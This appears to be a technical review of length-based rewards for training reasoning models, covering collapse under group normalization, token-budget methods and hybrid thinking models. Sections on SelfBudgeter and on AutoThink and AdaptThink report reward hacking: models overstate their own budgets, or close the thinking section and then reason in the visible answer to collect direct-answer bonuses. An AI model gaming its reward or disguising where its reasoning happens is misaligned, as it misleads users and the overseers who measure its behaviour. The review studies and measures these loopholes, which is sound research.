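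Wei and colleagues also measured how often all-wrong groups occur. With eight attempts per question, 13% of groups were all wrong in the first 50 steps and 8% in the last 100. These rates are much higher than average accuracy suggests. Lee and colleagues calculate that a 70% solve rate would produce practically no all-wrong groups of 16, and a 20% solve rate would produce them 2.8% of the time. But solve rates vary a lot between questions, and a model that gets most questions right can still fail some of them every time.

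### Does this explain the collapses?

Lee and colleagues also prove that when a group consists of two wrong attempts of different lengths, each advantage has a size of exactly 1. They then state that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge, which contradicts their proof. In the proof, the advantage is the difference in length divided by twice the standard deviation. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so the result is 1 however close the lengths are. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed 3.87.

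The advantage per token of difference does grow without limit. Two wrong attempts get +1 and −1 whether their lengths differ by one token or a thousand. This would be enough to keep pushing responses shorter after the differences have stopped mattering, but it wouldn't produce the "explosive" updates that Lee and colleagues describe.

A more serious problem is that the printed formula penalizes wrong attempts less as they get longer, while the paper's analysis assumes the opposite. A wrong attempt of length L loses β(1 − L/Lmax) in reward, so with β at 0.10, one of 100 tokens loses 0.099 and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.002. In an all-wrong group, normalization would therefore favor the longest attempt. The appendix repeats the formula for each value of β, so this is probably not a mistake in one equation, although the code the team ran may differ from the formula.

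The order of the collapses fits the formula better than the analysis. Collapse began later as β increased, at step 600 for β = 0.01, step 800 for 0.05, and step 1,000 for 0.10. A larger β should delay collapse if β penalizes short wrong answers, but bring it forward if β penalizes long ones. Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to chance early in training, which is possible with one run per value.

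The published rewards don't settle the matter either. The appendix gives formulas for nine rewards. Lee and colleagues class six as applying a length signal to wrong answers, and all six collapsed. Only one of the six, the plain c − 0.3L/Lmax, penalizes long wrong answers more than short ones. ReCut gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, so it penalizes short ones most. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, so by Lee and colleagues' own argument it should have been safe, but it fell to 55.8%. Their totals are also hard to follow, because they report collapses in eight of eight rewards of one kind and one of six of the other, which makes fourteen rewards rather than eleven.

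They also name a small but constant pressure toward shorter wrong answers in mixed groups. At β = 0.01, two wrong attempts 4,000 tokens apart would differ in advantage by about 0.01, while a right and a wrong attempt differ by more than 2.

Every reward that collapsed also scores a short right answer higher than a long one. When all 16 attempts at a question are right, length alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight. All 16 are right 44% of the time on a question with a 95% solve rate and 85% of the time at 99%. Lee and colleagues treat this effect as a secondary cause that explains why one correct-only run collapsed, but it could account for all of the collapses. In the table above, one of five runs survived. If β made no difference, that survivor would be one of the two correct-only runs 40% of the time.

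Penalizing long wrong answers still looks like a bad idea. The arithmetic for all-wrong groups is sound, the plain penalty ended at 68.0% on MATH-500 with 561 tokens, and the Kimi reward, which also penalizes long wrong answers, collapsed in Yuan and colleagues' runs. But the experiment does not show that even a tiny penalty on wrong answers makes collapse inevitable, or that removing the penalty makes training safe. The closest thing to a control is accuracy-only GRPO, which stayed at 88.8% on MATH-500 while its responses became 26% shorter.

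### ACOER, the proposed remedy

Lee and colleagues propose the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward, or ACOER. A wrong answer earns nothing for its length. A right answer earns:

r = 1 + α · log(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / log 6

The budget B is 85% of the running average length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. A right answer that uses half the budget earns a bonus of 0.70α, and one that uses all of it earns none. The weight α starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% per step, up to 0.50, as long as accuracy holds. If accuracy falls by more than two points over 100 steps, α shrinks by 5% per step.

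The formula's logarithm is undefined once an answer is 20% over budget, which is only 2% longer than the average right answer. The code presumably gives such answers no bonus. If it does, all right answers longer than the budget score the same, and a group made up entirely of them would not push the model toward shorter answers.

It's less clear that the adaptive parts work as Lee and colleagues intend. They say the moving budget prevents growing bonuses for small savings, but a shrinking budget makes each token saved worth more, while a fixed maximum keeps its value constant. Lowering α when accuracy drops is a sensible precaution in groups with both right and wrong answers. In groups where every answer is right, α cancels just as λ does, so lowering it has no effect where the pressure to shorten is strongest.

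The results are still much better than those of the other length rewards. The table shows accuracy and average tokens after 1,200 steps, except for accuracy-only GRPO, whose results are from step 1,000.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
| Accuracy only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
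| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |
| Correct-only, run 1 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| Penalty on every attempt | 68.0%, 561 | 0.0%, 1,810 | 32.5%, 1,222 |

ACOER cut tokens by 62% on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, and by 33% and 46% on the harder sets. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by two questions out of 30, but Lee and colleagues say that their small accuracy gains are not statistically significant. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

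ACOER and the first correct-only run used similar numbers of tokens on OlympiadBench but differed by 22 points, so shorter responses alone can't explain the gap. But the ACOER figures come from a single run, which is weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse, since two correct-only runs with the same reward ended 25 points apart on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues also tabulate no version of ACOER with one of its three parts removed, and they leave models of 7 billion parameters or more to future work.

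### Collapse when wrong answers carry no length penalty

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports length collapse under a reward that should be safe according to Lee and colleagues. An attempt earned 1 if it was right and no longer than 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise, so the length of a wrong answer made no difference. Lee and colleagues also argue that rewards with a fixed threshold can't cause collapse, because the reward doesn't change with length on either side of the threshold.

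Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per question. When they used only the questions that the model solved half the time or less, response length collapsed and scores on several test sets fell sharply. Training was stable with only the easier questions, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about as good as with the full set.

In one example, the model trained on hard questions had to find the area covered by a disk of radius 1 as its center moves along a segment of length 5. It used the area of a single disk and answered 3. The model trained on easy questions worked through the shape and got the correct answer, 13.

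Wu and colleagues first attribute the collapse to "the length penalty on incorrect rollouts", but their reward has no such penalty. In their appendix, they more plausibly attribute it to normalization, which magnified the advantages of the few right answers. If one attempt in four is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73, and if three are right, each gets +0.58. Right answers longer than 4,000 tokens earn nothing, so on a hard question the attempt with the large advantage is always fairly short and sometimes lucky. Wu and colleagues therefore agree with Lee and colleagues that normalization is involved, but not about which attempts it magnifies.

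They also tested what happens when some attempts have no influence on training. In these runs, they sampled 24 attempts per question.

- When they left out every wrong attempt, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely after about 400 steps. The only remaining contrast was between short right answers, which scored 1, and long right answers, which scored 0.
- Leaving out short wrong answers and long right ones had a similar effect, since every short attempt that remained was right.
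- When they left out only the long right answers, responses were longer and accuracy was higher than with the original reward.

Short wrong answers that score zero seem to protect against collapse, because they are the only training signal that a short answer can fail. Some rewards build on this by punishing short wrong answers. A length reward that applies only to correct answers can also keep this protection, as long as the wrong attempts stay in the group.

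In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a continuous penalty on long wrong answers did not always cause a runaway collapse. With the Kimi reward at a weight of 0.4, response length fell and then leveled off over several hundred steps. The resulting model did best when they limited responses to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy stagnated or dropped when they allowed 32,000.

Their recommended recipe uses the easier questions and 24 attempts per question, and usually cuts every attempt off at the target length. They tried it on six Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-1.7B, the model that Lee and colleagues used, average accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.0% to 38.8% and responses shrank from 17,700 tokens to 11,200. On the 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at 60.8% and responses shrank from 6,900 tokens to 5,100, but the share of questions it solved at least once in eight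 tries fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a difference of two questions out of 30.

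## Stated token budgets: L1 and StartLux-Decision

A token budget sets a target length, whereas most of the length rewards in the previous two sections only favored shorter responses. In L1, the user writes the budget in the prompt, and in a later method, SelfBudgeter, the model writes its own. The developers of the StartLux-Decision models used the same budget in the reward for every question. None of these models stopped reasoning entirely, but they answered too early when the budget was too small for the problem, and one model lost accuracy while using less than half its budget.

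### L1's two rewards

Aggarwal and Welleck started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. To each training question they added an instruction to think for n tokens, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained it for 700 steps with this reward, where L is the length of the response:

r = c − 0.0003|n − L|

The result is L1-Exact. Another 120 steps produced L1-Max, which can also treat n as a ceiling. Its reward is:

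r = c × (0.5 + 0.0003(n − L)), with the bracket held between 0 and 1

The exact-length reward falls by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens above or below the target, which is 16 times the rate in the first section's worked example. Missing the target by about 3,333 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. A correct solution that runs 5,000 tokens over earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 earned by a wrong answer exactly on target, so training would favor the wrong answer.

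L1's training couldn't produce a miss that large, because the context stopped at about 4,000 tokens. Even a miss of 3,333 tokens required a target below about 667 tokens or above 3,333. But the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* describes training with L1 rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. If the developers kept L1's coefficient, a correct 6,024-token solution to a question with a 1,024-token budget would have scored half a point less than a wrong answer of exactly 1,024 tokens.

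The exact-length reward can also encourage padding. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer in 500 tokens earns −0.05, slightly less than a wrong answer padded to 4,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model to reach the target "even when a correct answer could be generated with fewer tokens".

L1-Max has neither problem, since a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length and a right answer never gets less than that. The reward for a right answer is 0.5 at the ceiling, rising to 1 at 1,667 tokens under it and falling to 0 at 1,667 tokens over. With a ceiling of 4,000, any right answer of up to 2,333 tokens gets the full reward, so guessing has no advantage over reasoning for 2,000 tokens. Reasoning all the way to the ceiling halves the reward for a right answer, so it raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of being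 right.

Group normalization is also less dangerous here. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the exact-length reward is highest for the attempt closest to the target length, not the shortest one. The maximum-length reward, like a correct-only penalty, gives every wrong attempt zero. This probably helps explain why L1 did not collapse as the Kimi reproductions did.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later comparison of length rewards, misstates both formulas. Its exact-length reward gives wrong answers −0.5 instead of 0, so a right answer would have to miss the target by 5,000 tokens, not 3,333, to score as low as a wrong answer on target. Its maximum-length reward has L − n instead of n − L, which, taken literally, would give the highest reward to right answers far over the ceiling. This is presumably a slip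 in the table, since the L1-Max models trained for the paper wrote much shorter responses than the model they started from.

### L1 at small and large budgets

The table shows L1's accuracy on two years of AIME. It doesn't give a token count for the large-budget rows, but the largest target in the evaluation was 3,600 tokens. The last two rows show models whose reward had no length term.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
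|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |
| L1-Exact, large budget | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max, large budget | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Starting model, further trained with a 4,000-token limit | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| Starting model | 40.2% | 27.3% |

On these problems, L1 gave 40% to 60% fewer correct answers with a 1,024-token budget than with a large one. Even with the large budget, it was less accurate than the starting model, though much of that gap comes from the 4,000-token training limit, which lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by eight points even when training included no length reward.

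Small budgets did much less harm on easier problems. L1-Max scored 78.3% on MATH with an average of 541 tokens, while a non-reasoning model of the same size scored 73.4% with 554. L1-Max had learned to write useful short solutions rather than guess.

Aggarwal and Welleck show L1-Exact's attempts at one problem with two token budgets. The problem asks for the largest real part of an expression in a complex number. With a 512-token budget, the model set the problem up correctly, but in the last step, which was to take the square root of 104,976 + 186,624, it got 391,600 for the sum instead of 291,600. It answered 625.6 instead of 540. With a budget of 3,600 tokens, it did the addition correctly. The first answer is premature in the sense of the first section, since checking the addition would have taken only a few more tokens and caught the mistake. This is a single chosen example, but words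 associated with checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

L1's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but long and short responses offset each other in that average, and the typical miss was about 18%. Another 500 steps of training reduced the typical miss to 10%, but accuracy at large budgets fell slightly. Aggarwal and Welleck say this is probably because stricter adherence left the model less room to write longer solutions to harder problems. On general-knowledge questions, the average length was about 40% off target, mostly at large budgets, where the model had little use for the extra tokens.

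Liu and colleagues trained their own L1-Max models from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The original model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, using 15,956 tokens on average. Accuracy fell to 15.0% with a ceiling of 1,024 tokens and to 20.0% with a ceiling of 4,096, where the model used only 1,718 tokens on average. The bonus for finishing under the ceiling plausibly explains why the model left more than half of its 4,096-token budget unused on problems it was getting wrong.

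They also found that training became unstable when they raised the maximum response length from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. They attribute this to the larger range of budgets, which leaves few training examples near any one budget. The HyperCLOVA developers chose from only five budgets. They say they did this to speed up learning, but it would also give each budget more training examples.

### BudgetThinker and SelfBudgeter

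Two other methods make sure that a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, however badly it misses the budget. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, give 0.7 for a right answer, 0.15 for the required format and up to 0.15 for length:

length reward = 0.15 × max(0, 1 − γ((B − L)/B)²)

γ is 1 for responses under the budget and 16 for responses over it, so the length reward reaches zero at 25% over. The model collects this reward whether or not its answer is right. During generation, the system also inserts a special marker after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much is left.

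A bare guess gets almost no length reward because it uses almost none of the budget. A wrong answer that fills the budget gets the full 0.15, so the reward favors padding a guess over leaving it short. A model can lose at most 0.15 by overrunning, so overrunning increases its expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 21 percentage points, however long the solution gets. Under L1-Exact, the penalty for overrunning by 5,000 tokens is larger than the reward for a right answer.

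*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its own token budget before it starts on the solution. A right answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how close the response's length is to the budget. Within each range, the reward follows a cosine curve borrowed from earlier work. A response whose length falls outside a set tolerance around the budget gets the lowest reward in its range. The model also loses 0.4 if its budget exceeds the length of the starting model's answer to that question, unless that answer was wrong. Even with this penalty, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, because it gets at least 0.1 and a wrong one gets at most 0.

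The table compares the four rewards at a budget of 2,000 tokens, assuming the correct format throughout. For SelfBudgeter, it also assumes a 10% tolerance and an acceptable budget.

| Response | L1-Exact | L1-Max | BudgetThinker | SelfBudgeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Right, 7,000 tokens | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
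| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, a few tokens | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.50 |

BudgetThinker's reward barely improved accuracy on hard problems. Wen and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 by stopping each response at the budget and asking for a final answer. It scored 28.9% with 10,000 tokens and 16.3% with 2,000, while the untrained model scored 28.9% and 14.8%. ThinkPrune, an earlier method that trains with a shrinking length limit, scored about the same as both. On easier problems, BudgetThinker scored higher than the others at most budgets. Wen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems need longer reasoning and that restricting length does not by itself produce better solutions.

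They first trained on budgets of 6,000 tokens, then reduced them in stages to 2,000. After the first stage, only 47.0% of responses to MATH-500 stayed within a 2,000-token budget, compared with 86.8% after the last reduction. Over that last reduction, from 3,000 to 2,000, accuracy at a 10,000-token budget fell from 87.2% to 85.2%. A further stage with mixed budgets restored it to 87.4%, but adherence to the 2,000-token budget fell to 79.8%. The accuracy differences are small for a test of 500 questions.

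SelfBudgeter's results on hard problems were better, but they depended on how strictly the reward enforced the model's estimate. Li and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and averaged three runs on the 30 questions of AIME 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.2% | 14,444 |
| L1-Max, 3,600-token ceiling | 17.9% | 5,214 |
| SelfBudgeter, fixed tolerance of 20% | 10.0% | 1,546 |
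| SelfBudgeter, tolerance tightened steadily | 21.1% | 4,288 |

With a fixed tolerance, the model cut its reasoning by almost 90% and lost more than half its right answers. The version that worked began with a tolerance of six times the budget, which barely constrained the model, and narrowed it to 10% by the end of training. The final model gave about one fewer right answer in 90 than the starting model. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 30.0%, one point above its starting model, and used 45% fewer tokens.

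The L1-Max row comes from Li and colleagues' own reproduction, whose responses averaged 45% over the token limit in the prompt. L1 kept to its token budgets well in the original experiments, but that evidently doesn't carry over to every reproduction or to problems this hard.

A model that sets its own budget can also earn reward without solving anything. When the tolerance was fixed and loose, the model first learned to match its length to its budget, then began to overstate the budget and finish near the bottom of the permitted range, where right answers earn most. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking. It affects the usefulness of the estimate more than the answer, since a user relying on the stated budget would expect too long a wait.

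On the 1,319 grade-school problems of GSM8K, some of the trained model's responses were at least 30% shorter than the starting model's. Of these, 173 were right where the original was wrong, and 20 were wrong where the original was right. In one of those 20 problems, two tanks hold equal numbers of fish, and twice their total is 28. The starting model correctly answered that each tank has 7. The trained model took 28 to be twice the number in one tank and got 14. It then checked its answer using the same misreading, so it missed the error.

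### A budget built into the reward: StartLux-Decision

The StartLux-Decision models choose among listed options and assign each a probability, for tasks such as routing requests or verifying the work of other AI systems. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a version that first answers without reasoning. If its top probability is below 0.9, it reasons for up to 4,096 tokens and combines the two answers, giving the second three-quarters of the weight.

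The budget B is in the training reward, and the prompt doesn't mention it:

r = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 × max(0, L − B)

S scores the probabilities that a frozen copy of the starting model gives before and after the reasoning against the right answer. L is the length of the reasoning trace, and a trace of eight tokens or fewer earns zero. As in DeepSeek-V3.2, the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty weight doesn't cancel.

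The length penalty applies only above the budget and grows with each extra token, so a model gains no reward by cutting a 400-token trace to 40. On a multiple-choice question, S is 1 higher for a fully confident right answer than for a fully confident wrong one. With a 512-token budget, a trace that runs to the 4,096-token limit loses 0.36, so the extra reasoning must raise the chance of a confident right answer by about 36 percentage points to offset the penalty. With a 3,072-token budget, it must raise that chance by only about 10 points.

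Zhuang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several budgets. They tested it on 2,986 held-out questions similar to the training questions, and on DecisionPivot, a benchmark of 7,800 items that need calculation or careful rule-following, such as deciding what a written policy requires for a particular data request. The items come in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both items correctly.

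| 4-billion-parameter model | Held-out accuracy | Held-out tokens | Traces that finished | DecisionPivot pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 74.6% | 511 | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 74.3% | 677 | 99.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 (released) | 74.8% | 722 | 99.3% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 1,186 | 91.6% | 61.7% |

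The 512-token budget roughly halved the reasoning and lowered pair accuracy by 7.5 points. A different scoring rule with the same budget gave 53.8%, so the choice of S did not cause the drop. On the held-out questions, the 512-token budget halved the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell only on DecisionPivot, much as Ling and colleagues' models lost the most accuracy on problems unlike their training questions.

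Removing the penalty gave the highest pair accuracy, 61.7%, but the traces on DecisionPivot were 40% longer. About a third of them did not finish within the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. The penalty is therefore useful, because without it reinforcement learning barely improved the model's ability to stop.

Zhuang and colleagues also grouped the DecisionPivot items by the length of the model's trace before reinforcement learning, and measured the change in accuracy in each group for the two larger budgets. With a 2,048-token budget, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points on items where its trace had been under 512 tokens, but lost 5.9 points where it had been 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. With a 3,072-token budget, that loss was 4.2 points. The overall scores for both budgets are within about a point of the starting model's, so they don't show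 the loss on long calculations.

Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model had a different problem. More than half of its DecisionPivot traces ran to the limit without finishing. Accuracy on those items rose by 7.3 points after training. On items with finished traces of 2,048 to 4,095 tokens, it fell by 5.8 points with a 2,048-token budget and by 3.4 points with a 3,072-token budget. Overall pair accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.1% with the smaller budget and to 59.9% with the larger one. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged only 313 tokens on the held-out questions before training, and training made no clear difference to it.

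Some of these gains and losses may come from how the items were grouped. If the traces vary from one run to the next, items whose long trace finished the first time will include some lucky successes, and a second run would score lower on them even with no training. Items whose trace failed to finish would improve for the same reason. But this can't explain why scores fell more with the 2,048-token budget than with the 3,072-token one on the same items, or why they dropped at 512 tokens across the whole benchmark.

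Missing reasoning can have causes other than a length penalty. Before Zhuang and colleagues taught these models to reason, they had trained them to answer decision questions directly. When prompted to reason, the 4-billion-parameter model then wrote little or no reasoning on about 40% of questions, while the 9-billion-parameter model kept writing until it reached the length limit on about 70%. Training each model on a few thousand to 21,000 worked examples fixed much of this before they added the length penalty.

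### Asking for a budget without training for it

Users can also state a token budget in the prompt of a model that was not trained to follow one. Wen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model followed such budgets poorly on MATH-500. According to unconfirmed figures, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, so quadrupling the requested length made the response only 70% longer. Its accuracy on grade-school problems reportedly stayed about the same.

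Flat accuracy would be unsurprising on problems this easy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the same model on GSM8K without its thinking mode, and 97% of its responses finished within 512 tokens, with 92.0% accuracy. On such problems, an untrained model that follows its budget loosely mostly wastes tokens. This does more harm when the software also enforces the limit. In Verma's test with thinking on and a hard limit of 256 tokens, the software cut off every response during its thinking section, and accuracy was 8.4%. Training with a budget reward is meant to prevent that by teaching the model to answer in time, but the model may then answer before it has worked out the problem.

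## Reasoning written outside the thinking section: hybrid reasoning models

A hybrid reasoning model can think before it answers or answer directly. Some released models, including Qwen3, leave that choice to the user. In May 2025, three research teams published methods for training a model to make the choice itself, answering easy questions directly and reasoning at length about hard ones. The rewards in these methods depend mainly on which mode a response is in, and the training program identifies the mode from the first token. A model can therefore earn the reward for a direct answer while doing its reasoning in the visible answer, and at least one of the trained models did.

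### A higher reward for direct answers

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared thinking with answering directly on DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. To make the model answer directly, they started its response with an empty thinking section. On the three easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, direct answers were about as accurate as reasoned ones and much shorter. On AIME 2024, the model was right 24.2% of the time when it answered directly and 53.5% when it thought first.

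Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, found that if the prompt puts an ellipsis after the opening think tag, a distilled model sometimes closes the thinking section immediately and sometimes reasons first, more or less at random and regardless of how hard the question is. Their method, AutoThink, uses GRPO to train the model to choose better. A right answer earns a reward of 1 after thinking and 2 without it, while a wrong answer earns 0 after thinking and −1 without it.

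With this reward alone, the model soon used its thinking mode on every question, so Tu and colleagues trained it in three stages. The first stage lowers the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of the batch. The second uses the original reward alone. The third adds a length term that favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

### The loophole

AutoThink's training program classifies a response as direct if it begins with the closing think tag, regardless of what follows. Suppose long reasoning gives a correct answer with probability p wherever the model writes it. The average reward is then p if the reasoning is inside the thinking section and 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, if it comes after an immediate closing tag. Moving the reasoning outside the thinking section therefore raises the average reward when p is above one half.

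In the first stage of training, moving the reasoning outside the thinking section raises the expected reward on harder questions too. If 75% of the responses in a batch have a thinking section, a response with one gets a reward of 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so moving the reasoning raises the expected reward at any p above 25%. If every response has a thinking section, it does so at any p above zero.

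Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 1.5-billion-parameter AutoThink model after its first training stage in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*. On AIME 2024, 22.8% of its responses began with the closing thinking tag. These responses were meant to skip the thinking section, but they averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for the thinking responses.

Gan and colleagues show an AutoThink response to a problem about Aya, who walks 9 kilometers each morning and stops at a coffee shop. The model has to find how many minutes this takes at a certain speed. The response starts with the closing thinking tag, then continues with the kind of working normally found in a reasoning trace, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and a second closing tag. The answer, 204 minutes, is right, so the response would earn 2 points instead of 1 under the plain reward.

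Tu and colleagues' tests also suggest that the reasoning moved out of the thinking section. Before training, a prompt that made the 1.5-billion-parameter model skip this section lowered its average accuracy on five test sets from 48.6% to 37.5% and its average length from 10,633 tokens to 2,528. After all three training stages, forcing the model to skip the section gave 50.9% and 4,722 tokens, compared with 51.7% and 5,108 tokens when the model could either use the section or skip it. Some of the improvement could come from better short answers, but the forced responses still averaged 8,668 tokens on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues list the problem as a limitation and call it reward hacking.

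ConciseR's responses with empty think tags contained guesses, whereas hybrid models still do real reasoning outside the thinking section, so their accuracy holds up. But that reasoning reduces the token savings, and measurements that count only thinking tokens miss it.

### Thinkless: fine-tuning before the reward

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, collect a long answer from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model for each question, and put a control token in front of each answer to mark its style. They fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these pairs so that the token for short answers reliably leads to a short answer. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long answer, and −1 for any wrong answer.

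This reward has the same loophole, since a correct response that follows the short token earns 1 regardless of its length. The fine-tuning seems to keep the model from exploiting this loophole. In Gan and colleagues' tests, Thinkless's direct responses averaged only 402 tokens.

Fang and colleagues also had to change GRPO, which normally divides the control token's influence by the length of the response. The model therefore learned to use the token for long answers much more slowly than the one for short answers, and within 120 steps it had almost stopped writing long responses. They prevented this by giving the control token its own fixed weight. *ADaPT*, a later method, applies its efficiency reward only to the token that selects the mode, so it does not penalize correct long reasoning.

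Thinkless used the thinking mode on all AIME 2024 problems, about half of MATH-500 and 13% of GSM8K. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.1% to 81.8%, while token use fell by 55%. Fang and colleagues attribute a slight drop in accuracy to the fine-tuning. Gan and colleagues put the fine-tuned model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at about 10% before reinforcement learning, but Fang and colleagues measured 26% to 31% when they made it reason and 7% to 8% when they made it answer briefly. The low figure may therefore be due more to the model choosing the wrong mode than to lost ability. Gan and colleagues also object to the size of the fine-tuning set, which has about two million examples, 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning set.

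### AdaptThink: a small bonus and a single cap

AdaptThink adds 0.05 to the reward for any direct response, on top of 1 for a right answer. Skipping the thinking section therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than five percentage points. The starting model almost never closes the section immediately, so Zhang and colleagues begin half of the training attempts with the closing tag and the other half with a word such as "Alright".

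AdaptThink checked for hidden reasoning by searching direct responses for words such as "Wait". These words appeared in 4.2% of the direct responses from its 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.9% for the original model when made to answer directly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no increase. Gan and colleagues tested that smaller model on harder problems and found that its direct responses were much longer, averaging 2,281 tokens.

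The bonus can't be the only cause. A version of AdaptThink trained with no bonus wrote even longer direct responses, 3,246 tokens on average, although it answered fewer questions directly. In training, half of the attempts start with the closing tag, so the model can reason only in the visible answer. A reward for accuracy alone would encourage it to reason there.

Gan and colleagues describe AdaptThink as limiting all direct answers to the same maximum length. In describing their training, Zhang and colleagues mention only a 16,000-token context for every response, so the cap may be a detail of their code. A single cap works poorly when questions differ in difficulty. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 1,342 tokens of reasoning about a simple continued fraction, while a trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,552 tokens in its direct answers to AIME 2024 problems.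 A cap high enough for those AIME answers would let all the reasoning about the fraction pass as a direct answer.

### TNT: a cap for each question

TNT, a method from Gan and colleagues, sets the cap from the model's own visible solutions. It uses AutoThink's ellipsis prompt and works as follows for each training question.

1. The model makes several attempts, some with a thinking section and some without.
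2. The program takes the attempts with a thinking section and averages the number of tokens after the closing tag. This is the normal length of a written solution to that question.
3. Twice that average is the cap for direct answers. If no attempt has a thinking section, the cap is 1,000 tokens.
4. A direct answer over the cap earns −2, whether it is right or wrong. All other answers earn the same as under AutoThink's plain reward.

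In the continued-fraction example, the visible solution took 479 tokens. If that were the average, the cap would be 958 tokens, too few for the 1,342 tokens of reasoning. The TNT model answered the question directly and correctly in 579 tokens.

The table shows Gan and colleagues' results for methods that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy and token counts are averages over five test sets, mostly competition mathematics.

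| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens in direct responses | Direct responses, AIME 2024 | Direct responses, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.0% | 12,736 | none | 0% | 0% |
| Thinkless | 36.1% | 8,373 | 402 | 0% | 5.0% |
| AdaptThink, bonus of 0.05 | 36.1% | 5,104 | 2,281 | 44.2% | 71.8% |
| AutoThink, third stage | 40.0% | 6,352 | 2,570 | 13.3% | 47.6% |
| TNT | 41.0% | 5,893 | 837 | 1.7% | 29.4% |

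TNT was the most accurate and used 54% fewer tokens than the starting model. Most of that saving came from shorter thinking responses, not from skipping the thinking section. On AIME 2024, TNT thought first in over 98% of its responses, but its average length fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537. TNT's reward has no length term for thinking responses, so the training limit of 16,000 tokens is a more likely cause. A response that runs past the limit has no answer to score. Zhang and colleagues saw responses shorten for this reason when they trained with plain GRPO.

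Gan and colleagues estimate how often a model hides reasoning by measuring the share of its direct responses that contain words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". For TNT the share was below 10% on every test set. Thinkless had the lowest share and AutoThink the highest. Gan and colleagues also trained a model without the cap, using AutoThink's plain reward, and averaged the share over three of the test sets.

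| Training step | Without the cap | TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

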